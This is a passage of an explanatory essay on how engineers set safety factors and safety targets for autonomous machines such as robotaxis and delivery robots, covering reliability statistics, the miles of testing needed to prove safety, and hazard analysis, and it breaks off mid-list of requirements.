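# Safety Factors and the Release of Autonomous Machines to the Public

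## What a safety factor is, and what changes when a prototype is released

A safety factor is the ratio of the load a system can withstand to the load its designers plan for. Hansson noted in *Safe Design* (2006) that the Oxford English Dictionary traces the term to an engineering manual of 1858. Engineers have since used such ratios to decide how much stronger than necessary to make a bridge, a boiler or a crane. Autonomous machines, such as self-driving taxis and humanoid robots, raise the same question of how much margin is enough. But the ratio does not readily fit them, because software trained on data controls much of what they do, and nobody can express that software's strength as a load. Somebody still has to decide whether a given machine may operate among people who never agreed to take part in a trial.

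### A rope and its load

If a hoist's rope breaks at 10 tonnes and its heaviest planned lift is 2 tonnes, the safety factor is 10 divided by 2, or 5. The safety margin is the difference, 8 tonnes. Margins are more useful where a ratio would mean little. For example, air traffic controllers keep aircraft a minimum distance apart.

Regulators often set the safety factor by law. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2006) requires a factor of at least 5 for wire rope slings on building sites when their size is not covered by its load tables. Ropes that hoist people need a factor of at least 7.6 at a rope speed of 50 feet per minute and at least 9.2 at 300. *Links between the factor-of-safety and the reliability methods of design* (Latcha and Der Hovanesian, 1992) reports that typical values across mechanical engineering run from 1.1 to over 20, and that designers choose them from experience, testing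 and intuition.

If engineers knew the load and the strength exactly, a factor barely above 1 would be enough. *Factors of safety* (2025), an engineer's essay on wire rope, explains why they don't know either exactly. No one can foresee the largest load a rope will carry over its life. The steel and the diameter of the wires vary, and the rope weakens as it is damaged in service. Some writers therefore call the ratio a "factor of ignorance".

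A short calculation shows what the variation does. Suppose that the ropes of some type have a mean strength of 150 and that the loads have a mean of 100, in any unit, so that the factor is 1.5. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread around a mean, is 15 for the strength and 10 for the load. Suppose also that strength and load vary independently and that each follows the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Strength minus load then follows a bell curve too, with a mean of 50, and the rope breaks whenever that difference falls below zero. Elishakoff (2001), in *Interrelation Between Safety Factors and Reliability*, a study for NASA, derived the chance of this from two lines:

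β = (mean strength − mean load) / √(variance of strength + variance of load)

probability of failure = Φ(−β)

The variance is the square of the standard deviation, and Φ(−β) is the share of a bell curve that lies more than β standard deviations below its mean. Here the variances are 225 and 100, the square root of their sum is 18.0, and β is 50 / 18.0 = 2.77, so about 0.3% of hoists fail. If both standard deviations double, β halves and about 8% fail, although the safety factor is still 1.5.

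| Mean strength | Mean load | Standard deviations (strength, load) | Safety factor | β | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 100 | 15, 10 | 1.5 | 2.77 | 0.28% |
| 150 | 100 | 30, 20 | 1.5 | 1.39 | 8.3% |
| 249 | 100 | 50, 20 | 2.5 | 2.77 | 0.28% |

The last row shows that a factor of 2.5 is needed to bring the probability of failure back to 0.28% when the spread of the strength stays at 20% of its mean. If the spread grows in proportion to the strength, thicker rope improves reliability only up to a limit. β can never exceed the mean strength divided by its standard deviation, which is 5 here, so the probability of failure stays above roughly 3 in 10 million however large the factor is. Elishakoff concluded more generally that, with enough spread, no safety factor delivers the required reliability.

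Even these figures depend on the assumed shape of the probability curve. Hansson pointed out that test data on materials are often too few to tell one plausible curve from another, and that curves that agree in the middle can differ enormously at the extremes. With both standard deviations at 10% of their means and a safety factor of 1.5, the bell curve gives a failure probability of 0.28%, while the lognormal curve, which is skewed, gives 0.20%. At a safety factor of 2.5, the probabilities are about 1 in 80 million and 1 in 24 billion, so the first is some 300 times the second. The calculation is therefore least reliable for very rare failures, which are the ones that matter most in a machine that could kill somebody.

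A safety factor also has to cover more than variable loads and materials. The standard accounts that Hansson summarised add three more sources of failure: a wrong theory of how the part fails, an unforeseen way of failing, and human error in the design. None of these has a usable probability, and it is hard to see how a calculation could allow for the possibility that it is wrong.

Engineers disagree about what follows from this. Elishakoff would derive the safety factor from the required reliability, because a factor chosen any other way rests on experience, not theory. Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, preferred to use probabilities for setting priorities and judging safety measures, and to keep safety factors for dangers that have no meaningful probability.

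Aviation in effect keeps both, along with other safeguards. Acar, Kale and Haftka found in *Effects of Error, Variability, Testing and Safety Factors on Aircraft Safety* that a factor of 1.5 on its own corresponds to a failure probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, a range that includes the 0.28% above. In their simple model of an aircraft structure, conservative figures for the materials and certification tests reduced the probability to about 1 in 10 million. Real airliners fail even less often, which they thought might be due to cautious load specifications and structures with spare load paths. So even where the ratio works well, it is only one of several safeguards.

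### Why the ratio does not carry over to learned software

The rope calculation depends on three conditions: engineers can measure the load, they know how the rope fails, and more capacity always makes it safer. Learned components do not fully meet any of these conditions. A learned component is a part of a machine, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training data rather than written rules, such as the software a phone uses to recognise its owner's face. In a robotaxi, learned components detect pedestrians and may also choose the car's path.

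The "load" on such a component is a scene, and there is no scale on which a child stepping out from behind a van at dusk counts as 1.5 times a cyclist at noon. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) argues that physical machines have so many possible outcomes that listing them is close to impossible, and that training examples cover very few of them. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) adds that an image from a camera or laser scanner consists of so many numbers that every image lies far from every other, which makes it hard even to define which scenes the training data covered. The data may also come from different conditions than those the machine later meets, which engineers call distribution shift.

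Rope fails in familiar ways that a laboratory can reproduce, so designers can set one factor against permanent stretching and another against fatigue. The inner workings of a large neural network are too obscure for anyone to inspect them for gaps. A sound rope that holds 9 tonnes will also hold 1, but a network that has labelled thousands of difficult pictures correctly may still get an easy one wrong. The National Academies reproduce a well-known example in which a change too slight for the human eye to see made AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, label a school bus an ostrich.

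Extra capacity can have drawbacks even in nature. Hansson's encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors* observes that trees with thick trunks withstand storms better but may lose the competition for light to taller, slimmer ones. Still, if the only danger is that a rope will snap, a thicker rope is safer. In an autonomous machine, increasing one ability often creates a different danger. If developers tune a detector to miss fewer pedestrians, the car will also brake for more shadows, and the driver behind may run into it. A stronger robot arm is less likely to drop a patient but hits harder when it swings the wrong way.

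The machine's axles, joints and brake lines keep their ordinary safety factors. For the learned part, developers need to substitute statistical margins inside the component and physical margins around it, such as spare distance or limited force.

### Terms for what can go wrong

When there is no single load and strength to compare, safety engineers start from the harm. A hazard is a condition of the machine or its surroundings that can lead to harm. A wet kitchen floor is a hazard even before anyone slips on it. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Slipping on the kitchen floor is more likely than falling off the roof, but the roof may still be the greater risk because the fall is so much worse. Exposure is the amount of operation over which harm could occur, measured in miles, hours or actions. A painter who climbs a ladder every day has far more exposure than a householder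 who changes one light bulb a year.

A machine can cause harm through a fault or a functional insufficiency, and the difference matters a great deal for learned software. A fault is a part or program that does not do what its designers intended, such as a dead circuit in a smoke alarm. A functional insufficiency is a danger that arises when a machine works exactly as designed but the design cannot handle the situation. For example, an automatic door with no broken parts may close on a crawling child because its sensor is mounted too high to detect the child. In the car industry, ISO 26262 covers faults and ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies. A robotaxi with a failed camera has a fault. If the camera works but the network has never encountered an overturned lorry, the robotaxi has a functional insufficiency, and replacing parts will not fix it.

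One remedy is to limit the machine to an operational design domain, the set of stated conditions (places, speeds, weather, traffic) in which it is meant to operate. Hired electric scooters have a simple domain when they run only inside a mapped part of town and below a set speed. For cars, the engineering body SAE International grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5. A Level 4 car drives itself with no human help inside its domain, which might be dry motorways by day.

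No set of conditions eliminates the risk. The National Academies call a system safe when its risk is below the level society will tolerate, and that level depends on who bears the risk and for what purpose. For example, the Wright brothers accepted a danger in flight that no airline passenger would accept today.

### What release takes away

An experimental system, such as the Wrights' aeroplane, is a machine whose safety still depends on attendants, barriers, restricted places or short exposure. A robot that performs well in a laboratory usually has all four protections. Releasing it to the public removes them, often all at once, while its software may stay unchanged.

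During a trial, an attendant can stop the machine before it hits something, so what would have been a collision is only an entry in a log. A good trial record therefore reflects the machine and the attendant together, and is weak evidence about the machine alone unless someone also counts the interventions and works out what would have happened without them. When a cage keeps people out of a robot arm's reach, a wrong movement damages a crate, but in a care home the same movement can break someone's hip.

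A closed site also reduces risk, though less visibly. Staff know how the robot behaves, the floor is dry and the lighting does not change. A public building has toddlers, dogs, spilled drinks and people who push the robot to see what happens. The training data may not have covered each of these situations, and functional insufficiencies appear in such open-ended surroundings.

Short trials usually miss rare failures. If a robot does something dangerous once in 10,000 hours on average, a 200-hour trial has a 98% chance of not revealing it. In a fleet of 1,000 such robots, each working ten hours a day, it would happen about once a day.

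The same arithmetic applies to accuracy. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) point out in *What “Safe Robot” Means* that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time is a technical feat, but at 10,000 movements a day it makes 100 mistakes, which could be costly in a factory and deadly in a hospital. The robot would need 99.99% accuracy to make only one mistake a day, and an error rate of about 1 in 3.65 million to make only one a year. Most mistakes, such as a badly folded towel, harm nobody. But if only one in 1,000 led to an injury, the 99% robot would still hurt somebody every ten days. Fleets are also growing. Rachman and colleagues cite a projection of around 82,000 humanoid robots shipped in 2026, against roughly 2,500 in 2024.

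An error rate of 5% is considered excellent on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, while the National Academies put the failure rates that engineers can achieve in critical subsystems below one in a billion. Comparing these figures can easily overstate the gap between learned components and the older standard, because the first measures wrong labels on single pictures and the second measures failures of a whole subsystem. A car that misreads one video frame may well read the next one correctly. Even so, the academies judge the gap essentially impossible to close through statistical learning alone. They also found that developers have already put systems into public use without ensuring the properties that keep the public safe.

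A gap in a learned component is present in every machine that runs the same version of the software, so an unusual scene that makes one machine fail can make them all fail. This makes the problem worse than a flaw in a rope's steel, which usually endangers only one hoist or one batch.

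## Setting the safety target and working out the evidence it needs

Before release, a developer must show that the machine's risk does not exceed a set level, called the safety target. A target of zero is unworkable because any machine that moves could hit someone. No trial could confirm zero risk either, since a robot that has hurt nobody in a million hours may still hurt somebody in the next. Delaying release also does harm if the machine would replace something more dangerous. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, puts deaths on American roads in 2025 at 36,640. If robotaxis killed 20% fewer people per mile than human drivers do, keeping them off the road until they killed nobody would lead to more deaths.

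Zero deaths works better as a long-term aim for a whole transport system. *The Road to Zero* (Ecola, Popper and colleagues, 2018) sets out a vision of no US road deaths by 2050. Its premise is that drivers will always make some mistakes, so the system should keep those mistakes from killing anyone. But anyone deciding this year whether to approve one model of robotaxi needs a target that the model could meet.

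### Four kinds of target

Car makers commonly aim for the "absence of unreasonable risk". ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 both define safety this way, and a risk is unreasonable if society's moral standards make it unacceptable in its context. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to how a car behaves in traffic. For example, a car with no faults may correctly detect another driver cutting in and still brake so hard that the vehicle behind hits it. The phrase is broad enough to cover reckless behaviour that rarely ends in a crash. But it contains no number, so two engineers can study the same car and disagree about whether it passes. Liu and colleagues therefore also want an unbiased estimate of the overall crash rate.

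British safety regulators ask the operators of factories, railways and nuclear plants to make risk "as low as reasonably practicable". An operator must keep adding precautions until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. Suppose an extra sensor would prevent an average of 0.25 deaths over the life of a robot fleet, and society values preventing a death at £2 million. The sensor is then worth £500,000. The operator would probably have to fit it if it cost £1 million, but not if it cost £50 million.

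This rule maintains pressure to improve a machine that is already fairly safe. However, it requires estimating how much each precaution reduces the risk, which is hard for a learned component. A machine could also pass while remaining very dangerous, if nobody knew an affordable way to make it safer. The regulators therefore also set an upper limit on risk, which a machine normally may not exceed, whatever its benefits.

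Most people would first think of "better than a human" as the safety target, and for cars there is data on how safely humans drive. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND study, uses US figures for 2013 as its benchmark: 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The main objection to this target is that "a human" could mean an average driver, a sober one or a professional one. For humanoid robots, the target has a more basic problem, because there seems to be no comparable count of how many patients human carers drop per million lifts.

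The last kind of target is a fixed failure rate. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels. For a function that works continuously, level 1 allows less than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. Each higher level divides that limit by ten, so level 4 allows less than one in 100 million hours. Aviation regulators require a failure that could destroy an airliner to occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

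Engineers like fixed rates because they can divide them among the parts of a machine. But the rates apply to failures of a function, and a robotaxi that misreads an unusual scene may be working as designed. Rates borrowed from another industry can also be far too strict or too lax. At 25 mph, the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is equivalent to one death in about 3.7 million hours. A limit of one in a billion hours is about 270 times stricter. That may suit an aircraft with 300 people aboard, but it would keep many cars that could save lives off the road.

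### The miles needed if nobody dies

The human benchmark is the easiest of the four to check against road data. The simplest check is to drive a long way without killing anyone. If a car kills people at a rate of r per mile, the chance that it covers n miles without a death is

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

For 95% confidence, a statistician looks for the rate at which such a clean record would be a 5% fluke. This means e^(−rn) = 0.05, which gives rn = 3.0 and therefore

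upper bound on the rate ≈ 3 / n

This is the rule of three. A cook who has served 300 mussels without making anyone ill can claim, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than 1 in 100 such mussels are bad. Kalra and Paddock report that Google's test cars drove about 1.3 million miles from 2009 to 2015 without a death. By the same rule, we can conclude only that the cars' death rate was below 230 per 100 million miles, which is about 210 times the human rate.

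Kalra and Paddock calculated that the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to bring the bound down to 1.09. The distance depends on the confidence required. At 50%, which the car industry sometimes accepts for components, 64 million miles would be enough, while 99% would take 422 million. A developer can also apply a safety factor to the rate. If the cars' death rate must be no more than a tenth of the human rate, the factor is 10 and the cars must drive 2.75 billion miles without a death.

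A fleet that is safer than human drivers would often fail this test. A fleet as safe as human drivers has only a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, one twice as safe has a 22% chance, and one ten times as safe has about a 75% chance. A single death does not prove that the fleet is less safe than human drivers, but it raises the distance needed to 435 million miles, and a second death raises it to 578 million.

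### Choosing the human benchmark

The human rate has also changed since 2013. NHTSA gives 1.38 deaths per 100 million miles for 2021, 1.19 for 2024 and 1.10 for 2025. For the first half of 2026, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives 1.02, and the National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* gives 1.12. The first half of a year is usually safer than the second. The council, a private safety organisation, includes private roads in its count, according to Land Line's *Driving was up, but traffic fatalities were down in 2025* (2026). This may explain part of the gap between the two figures.

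Differences between places and drivers are larger. NHTSA estimates that state death rates in 2025 ranged from 0.47 per 100 million miles in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico. Rhode Island has so few deaths that its rate varies widely from year to year. A robotaxi with a rate of 1.0 would be a third safer than the average driver in Arizona (1.50) but 75% more dangerous than the average driver in Massachusetts (0.57).

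Drunk driving also raises the death rate. Potter reports in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* that 11,904 of the 39,254 road deaths in 2024 involved an alcohol-impaired driver. Excluding those deaths, without subtracting the small share of miles driven drunk, lowers that year's rate from 1.19 to about 0.83 deaths per 100 million miles.

| Human benchmark | Deaths per 100 million miles | Miles without a death needed to match it |
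|---|---|---|
| US, 2013 | 1.09 | 275 million |
| US, 2021 | 1.38 | 217 million |
| US, 2024, without drink-related deaths | 0.83 | 361 million |
| US, 2025 | 1.10 | 272 million |
| US, first half of 2026, regulator's count | 1.02 | 294 million |
| US, first half of 2026, safety council's count | 1.12 | 267 million |
| Massachusetts, 2025 | 0.57 | 526 million |
| New Mexico, 2025 | 1.59 | 188 million |

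So the choice of benchmark can nearly triple the evidence required, and developers have a motive to choose an easy one. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has written books on autonomous vehicle safety, complains of this in a post to a mailing list for safety engineers. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Koopman, 2025) gives the examples of counting only crashes in which the robotaxi was mostly at fault, or only those that led to an insurance payment. Developers can also compare a car that drives in easy conditions with a human average that includes hard ones. Including motorcycles in that average also makes the machine look safer, because Kalra and Paddock put the motorcycle death rate at about 20 times the overall rate. They kept motorcycles in their benchmark because some riders might later switch to autonomous cars. That makes sense for a forecast about all traffic, but a robotaxi seeking a permit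 should be compared with human-driven cars on the same streets.

### Proof that needs the exposure it is meant to permit

A large fleet will kill somebody eventually, so Kalra and Paddock also worked out the distance for a car with deaths on its record. If r₀ is the human rate and r₁ the car's true, lower rate, the distance is

n = r₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (r₀ − r₁))²

The 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and the 0.842 gives a car that really is safer an 80% chance of passing the test. For a car that is 20% safer than human drivers, r₁ is 0.872 per 100 million miles and n, the required distance, is 11.3 billion miles. Dropping the 0.842 reduces this to 5 billion, but then half of the cars that really are 20% safer would fail. The distance rises steeply as the car gets closer to human performance, because the difference between the rates is squared in the denominator. For a car that is only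 5% safer, it is 215 billion miles.

The time this takes depends on the fleet. Kalra and Paddock imagined 100 test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph, or about 22 million miles a year. Suppose instead that a company already runs a commercial service covering 4 million miles a week.

| Claim about deaths, at 95% confidence | Miles | 100 test cars | 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|
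| No worse than humans, if nobody dies | 275 million | 12.5 years | 69 weeks |
| At most a tenth of the human rate, if nobody dies | 2.75 billion | 126 years | 13 years |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years | 42 years |
| 20% better than humans | 11.3 billion | 518 years | 54 years |
| 5% better than humans | 215 billion | nearly 10,000 years | about 1,000 years |

A commercial fleet makes it practical to prove the first claim, but a company has such a fleet only after it has released its cars to the public. The public must therefore be exposed to the cars before the company can gather the evidence meant to justify that exposure. Test cars with attendants do not solve this problem, because their record partly reflects what the attendants do.

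Driving these test miles also puts people at risk. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would kill three people on average in 275 million miles, and a fleet 20% safer would kill about 99 over the 11.3 billion miles needed to prove it. Human drivers would have killed about 124 over the same distance, so the safer fleet would still have saved lives, though nobody could have known that at the start.

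Very dangerous machines are much easier to detect. If a fleet were ten times as deadly as human drivers, it would cause its first death after about 9 million miles on average, or a little over two weeks at 4 million miles a week. When Liu and colleagues ran Autoware, an open-source driving program, in simulated traffic, they estimated a crash roughly every 330 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. So a modest trial can keep the worst machines off the road, but it cannot show that the rest are safe enough. Kalra and Paddock therefore recommended pilot studies before widespread use, and regulations that change with the evidence.

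Regulators could also accept a weaker standard. Kalra and Paddock mention a test of "non-inferiority", in which the car must be at most slightly worse than human drivers. If regulators tolerated a death rate up to 20% above the human one, and the car was in fact 20% better than human drivers, the formula gives 2.8 billion miles instead of 11.3 billion. But the public may not welcome a car whose developer has shown only that its death rate is at most 20% above that of human drivers.

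Another option is to count something more common than deaths. *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (Bishop, 2016) proposed counting crashes, because seat belts and airbags will keep most crashes from killing anyone in driverless cars too. Bishop thought about 1 million miles would be enough, which 100 cars could cover in a year. Kalra and Paddock's figures are 1.6 million miles for reported crashes and 3.9 million for injuries, but these assume the cars have no such crashes or injuries over those distances, and human drivers have a reported crash about every 530,000 miles. To show that its cars are 20% safer than human drivers, a developer would need 65 million miles for crashes and 161 million for injuries, which would take about 16 and 40 weeks at 4 million miles a week.

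A commercial fleet can drive these distances, and crash counts are probably the best early evidence it can offer. But they can be used to estimate the risk of death only if crashes are fatal as often as they are with human drivers, about once in 174 reported crashes. If robotaxis had half as many crashes but each was twice as likely to kill, there would be just as many deaths. Their crashes could be more deadly if, for example, more of them involved pedestrians, who aren't protected by seat belts and airbags.

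### Why tests cannot confirm the lowest failure rates

Software engineers had the same arithmetic problem long before robotaxis. In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability of software on which lives depend. The rule of three shows why when it is applied to hours instead of miles.

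| Target | Less than one dangerous failure in | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 1,000 machines running nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 level 1 | 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 12.5 days |
| IEC 61508 level 2 | 1 million hours | 3 million | 4 months |
| IEC 61508 level 3 | 10 million hours | 30 million | 3.4 years |
| IEC 61508 level 4 | 100 million hours | 300 million | 34 years |
| Airliner system | 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 342 years |

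Butler and Finelli examined two ways around the problem. One is to use reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the falling rate at which engineers find bugs, but these still require far too much testing at these levels. The other is to have separate teams write several versions of a program, in the hope that the versions will not fail at the same time. Suppose that each of two versions fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both versions fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But if the second version also fails in just 1 of every 1,000 cases where the first fails, they fail together once in 100 million hours, which is 100 times as often.

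Butler and Finelli pointed out that no experiment can establish independence at such low rates. To rule out even that small overlap, testers would have to watch both programs for about 300 million hours, the kind of test they had hoped to avoid. The same doubt applies to two neural networks trained on similar pictures.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year using Bayesian statistics, which revise an initial degree of belief as data arrive. If every failure rate seems equally plausible at the start, then after t hours without a failure the chance of surviving another s hours is t / (t + s). A robot that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000. To be 99% sure of the next 1,000 hours, testers would need 99,000 hours without a failure. Littlewood judged in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*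 that only relatively modest claims of reliability can be scientifically justified.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that one part of IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at level 4, while another part states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. A level 4 rating therefore has to rest mostly on how engineers designed and checked the software.

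### What prior evidence can save

Before a road trial begins, engineers have already studied the car's design and tested its parts, and an assessor may reasonably give some credit for that work. But an optimistic assessor can assume the desired answer from the start. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Littlewood and others developed in the years around 2011, is an attempt to limit this. Zhao and colleagues applied it to self-driving cars in 2019.

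The assessor makes one limited statement, such as "I am 90% confident that this car kills at no more than a tenth of the human rate". The method then fills in everything the assessor left open in the way least favourable to the car. It places the remaining 10% of belief on a rate just above the target, where a dangerous car is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. If p is the target rate, ε the lower rate that the engineers aimed for and θ the assessor's initial confidence that they achieved it, then after n miles without a death

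odds that the car meets the target ≥ θ / (1 − θ) × e^((p − ε)n)

A final confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. If p is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and ε is a tenth of that, the formula gives the following distances.

| Initial confidence that the car is ten times as safe as a human | Miles without a death for 95% final confidence | Weeks at 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|
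| 10% | 524 million | 131 |
| 50% | 300 million | 75 |
| 80% | 159 million | 40 |
| 90% | 76 million | 19 |
| 95% | none | none |

An assessor who starts out 90% confident can accept 76 million miles where the rule of three requires 275 million. The two figures mean slightly different things, because the rule of three describes how often a test would mislead people and the Bayesian figure describes how strongly someone should believe the result, but the reduction is still considerable. Starting at 50% confidence gives no reduction, since the method assumes the worst about everything except that starting confidence. At 95%, the car needs no road miles because the assessor already believes what the trial was supposed to show.

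The source of the initial confidence is therefore crucial. With conventional software, it can come partly from mathematical proof. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, argued that engineers should design life-critical systems from the start to make such proofs feasible, with few interacting parts and simple ways of failing. The National Academies found that proof methods do not scale to large neural networks, which leaves developers dependent on testing. They also found that learned components rest on assumptions that nobody can check before deployment, such as that the training data varied in every way that matters. It is hard to see how an assessor could justify 90% confidence in a learned driving system before it has driven much among the public. That much confidence is more plausible for a small, simple program that only checks whether the path ahead is clear.

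Prior evidence helps even less when the target failure rate is very low. An assessor who was 90% confident that an airliner system failed less than once in 10 billion hours would still need about 830 million hours without a failure to be 95% confident that it failed less than once in a billion hours. That is fewer than the 3 billion hours needed without prior evidence, but still impossible to achieve.

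### What a software update does to the record

All of these calculations assume that the car doesn't change, so a clean record of 69 weeks at 4 million miles a week is good evidence only if the software stayed the same throughout. But a developer who discovers a dangerous flaw in week 10 has to fix it, and the fixed software differs slightly from the version that drove the first 40 million miles. Koopman warns that every software update, perhaps as often as weekly, and every change in the surroundings could invalidate earlier experience.

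If each weekly version were judged only on its own miles, the fleet could never provide much evidence that a version was safe. Four million miles without a death would put the upper bound at 75 deaths per 100 million miles, about 69 times the human rate. Ignoring the old record completely would also be too strict, since most updates change little and many remove a known danger. Engineers could use the old record as prior evidence for the new version, to the extent that they can show the update didn't reduce safety.

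That qualification limits what engineers can conclude from the old miles. If an update has a 10% chance of having made the car unacceptably dangerous, a billion clean miles on the old version do not reduce that chance. The risk also accumulates over repeated updates. If each weekly update has a 1% chance of introducing a serious defect, the chance of at least one such defect in a year is 41%. With conventional software, engineers can often limit this risk by showing that a change affects only certain functions. Retraining a neural network can alter its response to scenes unrelated to the reason for the update, so engineers need to repeat the tests on familiar scenes as well as test new ones.

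### Who bears the risk

Koopman argues that safety involves much more than the net rate of harm. He lists several "hot spots", serious problems that even an accurate average can hide, including negligent driving and the transfer of risk from one group to another. If a robotaxi protects its passengers better than a human driver would but more often fails to notice cyclists, total deaths may fall while the risk to cyclists rises.

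An average can hide a rise in deaths among one group of road users. Potter reports that 1,148 cyclists died in the US in 2025, 4% more than the year before, although total road deaths fell by 6.7%. Suppose that autonomous cars replaced all human drivers, doubled the deaths of cyclists and halved all others. About 2,300 cyclists would die each year, but total deaths would drop from 36,640 to about 20,000. Under a target based only on the average, this would count as a 45% improvement.

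One reply is that 16,600 fewer deaths are worth having regardless of who dies, and that human driving also spreads risk unfairly. This is a serious argument against banning every machine that increases anyone's risk. But the extra cyclists in this example die because of a design that somebody chose to release, they gain little from the service, and nobody asked them whether they accepted the risk. If engineers could correct the detector at modest cost, the overall saving in lives would not justify leaving it as it is. Both "absence of unreasonable risk" and "as low as reasonably practicable" would require the correction, but "better than a human" alone would not.

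Another objection is statistical. The smaller the group, the more miles it takes to detect a change in its risk. Americans drove about 3.3 trillion miles in 2025, with about 0.035 cyclist deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive some 8.7 billion miles without killing a cyclist to show that it was no worse, which would take 42 years at 4 million miles a week. The distance would be shorter in a city where robotaxis meet more cyclists per mile, but still very long. Checking many groups also makes false alarms likely. If a developer ran separate tests on 20 groups, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 64%.

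Koopman is therefore right to object to relying on the average alone, but death counts cannot solve the problem. Before the trial, a developer can name the groups most at risk, such as cyclists, pedestrians and wheelchair users, and then compare injuries and near misses for each group. For cyclists, the comparison could include how often the car passes too close.

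## Finding the hazards and limiting where the machine may operate

Developers can count near misses with cyclists or wheelchair users only if they have already thought about how their machine might endanger these people. Hazard analysis is the organised search for such dangers. Engineers ideally begin it before building anything, because changing a design is cheaper than modifying a fleet, and they turn the results into requirements for designers and testers.

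### A hazard analysis of a delivery robot

A hypothetical robot carries groceries along the pavement. It weighs 45 kg loaded, travels at up to 7 km/h and crosses side streets by itself, while a remote operator monitors several such robots. Its developers could use system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a matter of controlling the whole system as well as preventing its parts from failing. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the method into four steps: define the losses to prevent, map who or what controls the machine, identify commands that could be unsafe, and work out how those commands might come about.

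A loss is anything the people concerned would find unacceptable, such as an injury, a broken shop window or a pavement that a wheelchair user cannot get along. Leveson and Thomas define a hazard as a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss in the worst surroundings. "Brake failure" does not count, because it is only one possible cause of a hazard. The robot has at least three hazards:

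- It moves too fast to stop for a person in its path.
- It stands in a side street while traffic approaches.
- It blocks the pavement or a dropped kerb.

Developers could easily overlook the blocked kerb because the robot touches nobody. Humanoid Liability's *Sidewalk Delivery Robot Injuries*, an unsigned web page, describes a robot in Pittsburgh that in 2019 kept a wheelchair user who had crossed a busy junction from getting onto the pavement. A robot in the same place on an empty street would have harmed nobody, which is why the definition assumes the worst surroundings.

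In this robot's map of control, the driving software sends commands to the wheels, the cameras send back information, and the remote operator can tell the robot to stop or proceed. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* lists four ways a command can be hazardous. For the command "stop", they are as follows.

| How the command is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The software does not give it | The robot keeps moving as a toddler steps in front |
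| The software gives it in the wrong situation | The robot stops halfway across a side street |
| The software gives it too early or too late | The robot starts braking when the toddler is already too close |
| The command ends too soon or lasts too long | The robot waits for minutes on a dropped kerb |

In the last step, the engineers ask how each of these could happen. The robot might stop halfway across a street because the detector mistook a shadow for a person, because the operator pressed the wrong button, or because the robot lost its phone signal and its designers had programmed it to stop whenever that happened.

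### Rating the hazards and writing requirements

The developers cannot work on everything at once, so they rate the dangers. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for faults, has three scales they could use. Severity runs from 1 for light or moderate injuries to 3 for injuries likely to kill. Exposure here means the share of operating time the machine spends in the situation, rated 2 for less than 1%, 3 for 1% to 10% and 4 for more than 10%. Controllability is 1 if at least 99% of people could avoid the harm, 2 if at least 90% could and 3 if fewer could.

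Adding the three numbers is a shortcut for reading the standard's table. Totals of 7, 8, 9 and 10 correspond to levels A, B, C and D, with D requiring the strictest development. Below 7, ordinary quality control is enough. Plausible ratings for the robot might look like this.

| Event | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Total | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolls towards an adult, who can step aside | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 | none |
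| Rolls into a toddler | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 | B |
| Stops in a side street, so a cyclist swerves into traffic | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 | B |
| Blocks a kerb, leaving a wheelchair user in traffic | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 | B |

Blocking a kerb is rated as serious as hitting a toddler, although the robot is standing still. The ratings also depend on the design. A 60 kg robot at 11 km/h has 280 joules of kinetic energy, more than three times this robot's 85 joules. Humanoid Liability cites crash tests in which such a robot could severely injure a child. Without better evidence, the developers should treat the figure only as a reason to run their own tests. If they raised the severity for the toddler to 3, the level would rise to C.

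According to *Safety*, a textbook chapter on software with learned components, rough categories such as "likely" and "very unlikely" are enough for deciding which hazards to tackle first. That seems right, but they are a weaker basis for leaving a hazard alone, since one wrong guess about exposure can move an event across the threshold for action.

The engineers then turn each hazard around to get a requirement. Leveson and Thomas recommend saying what the machine must achieve without prescribing a solution, and adding a second requirement in case the hazard occurs anyway. For the robot, this could give:

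- The robot must always be able to stop within the distance it can see to be clear.
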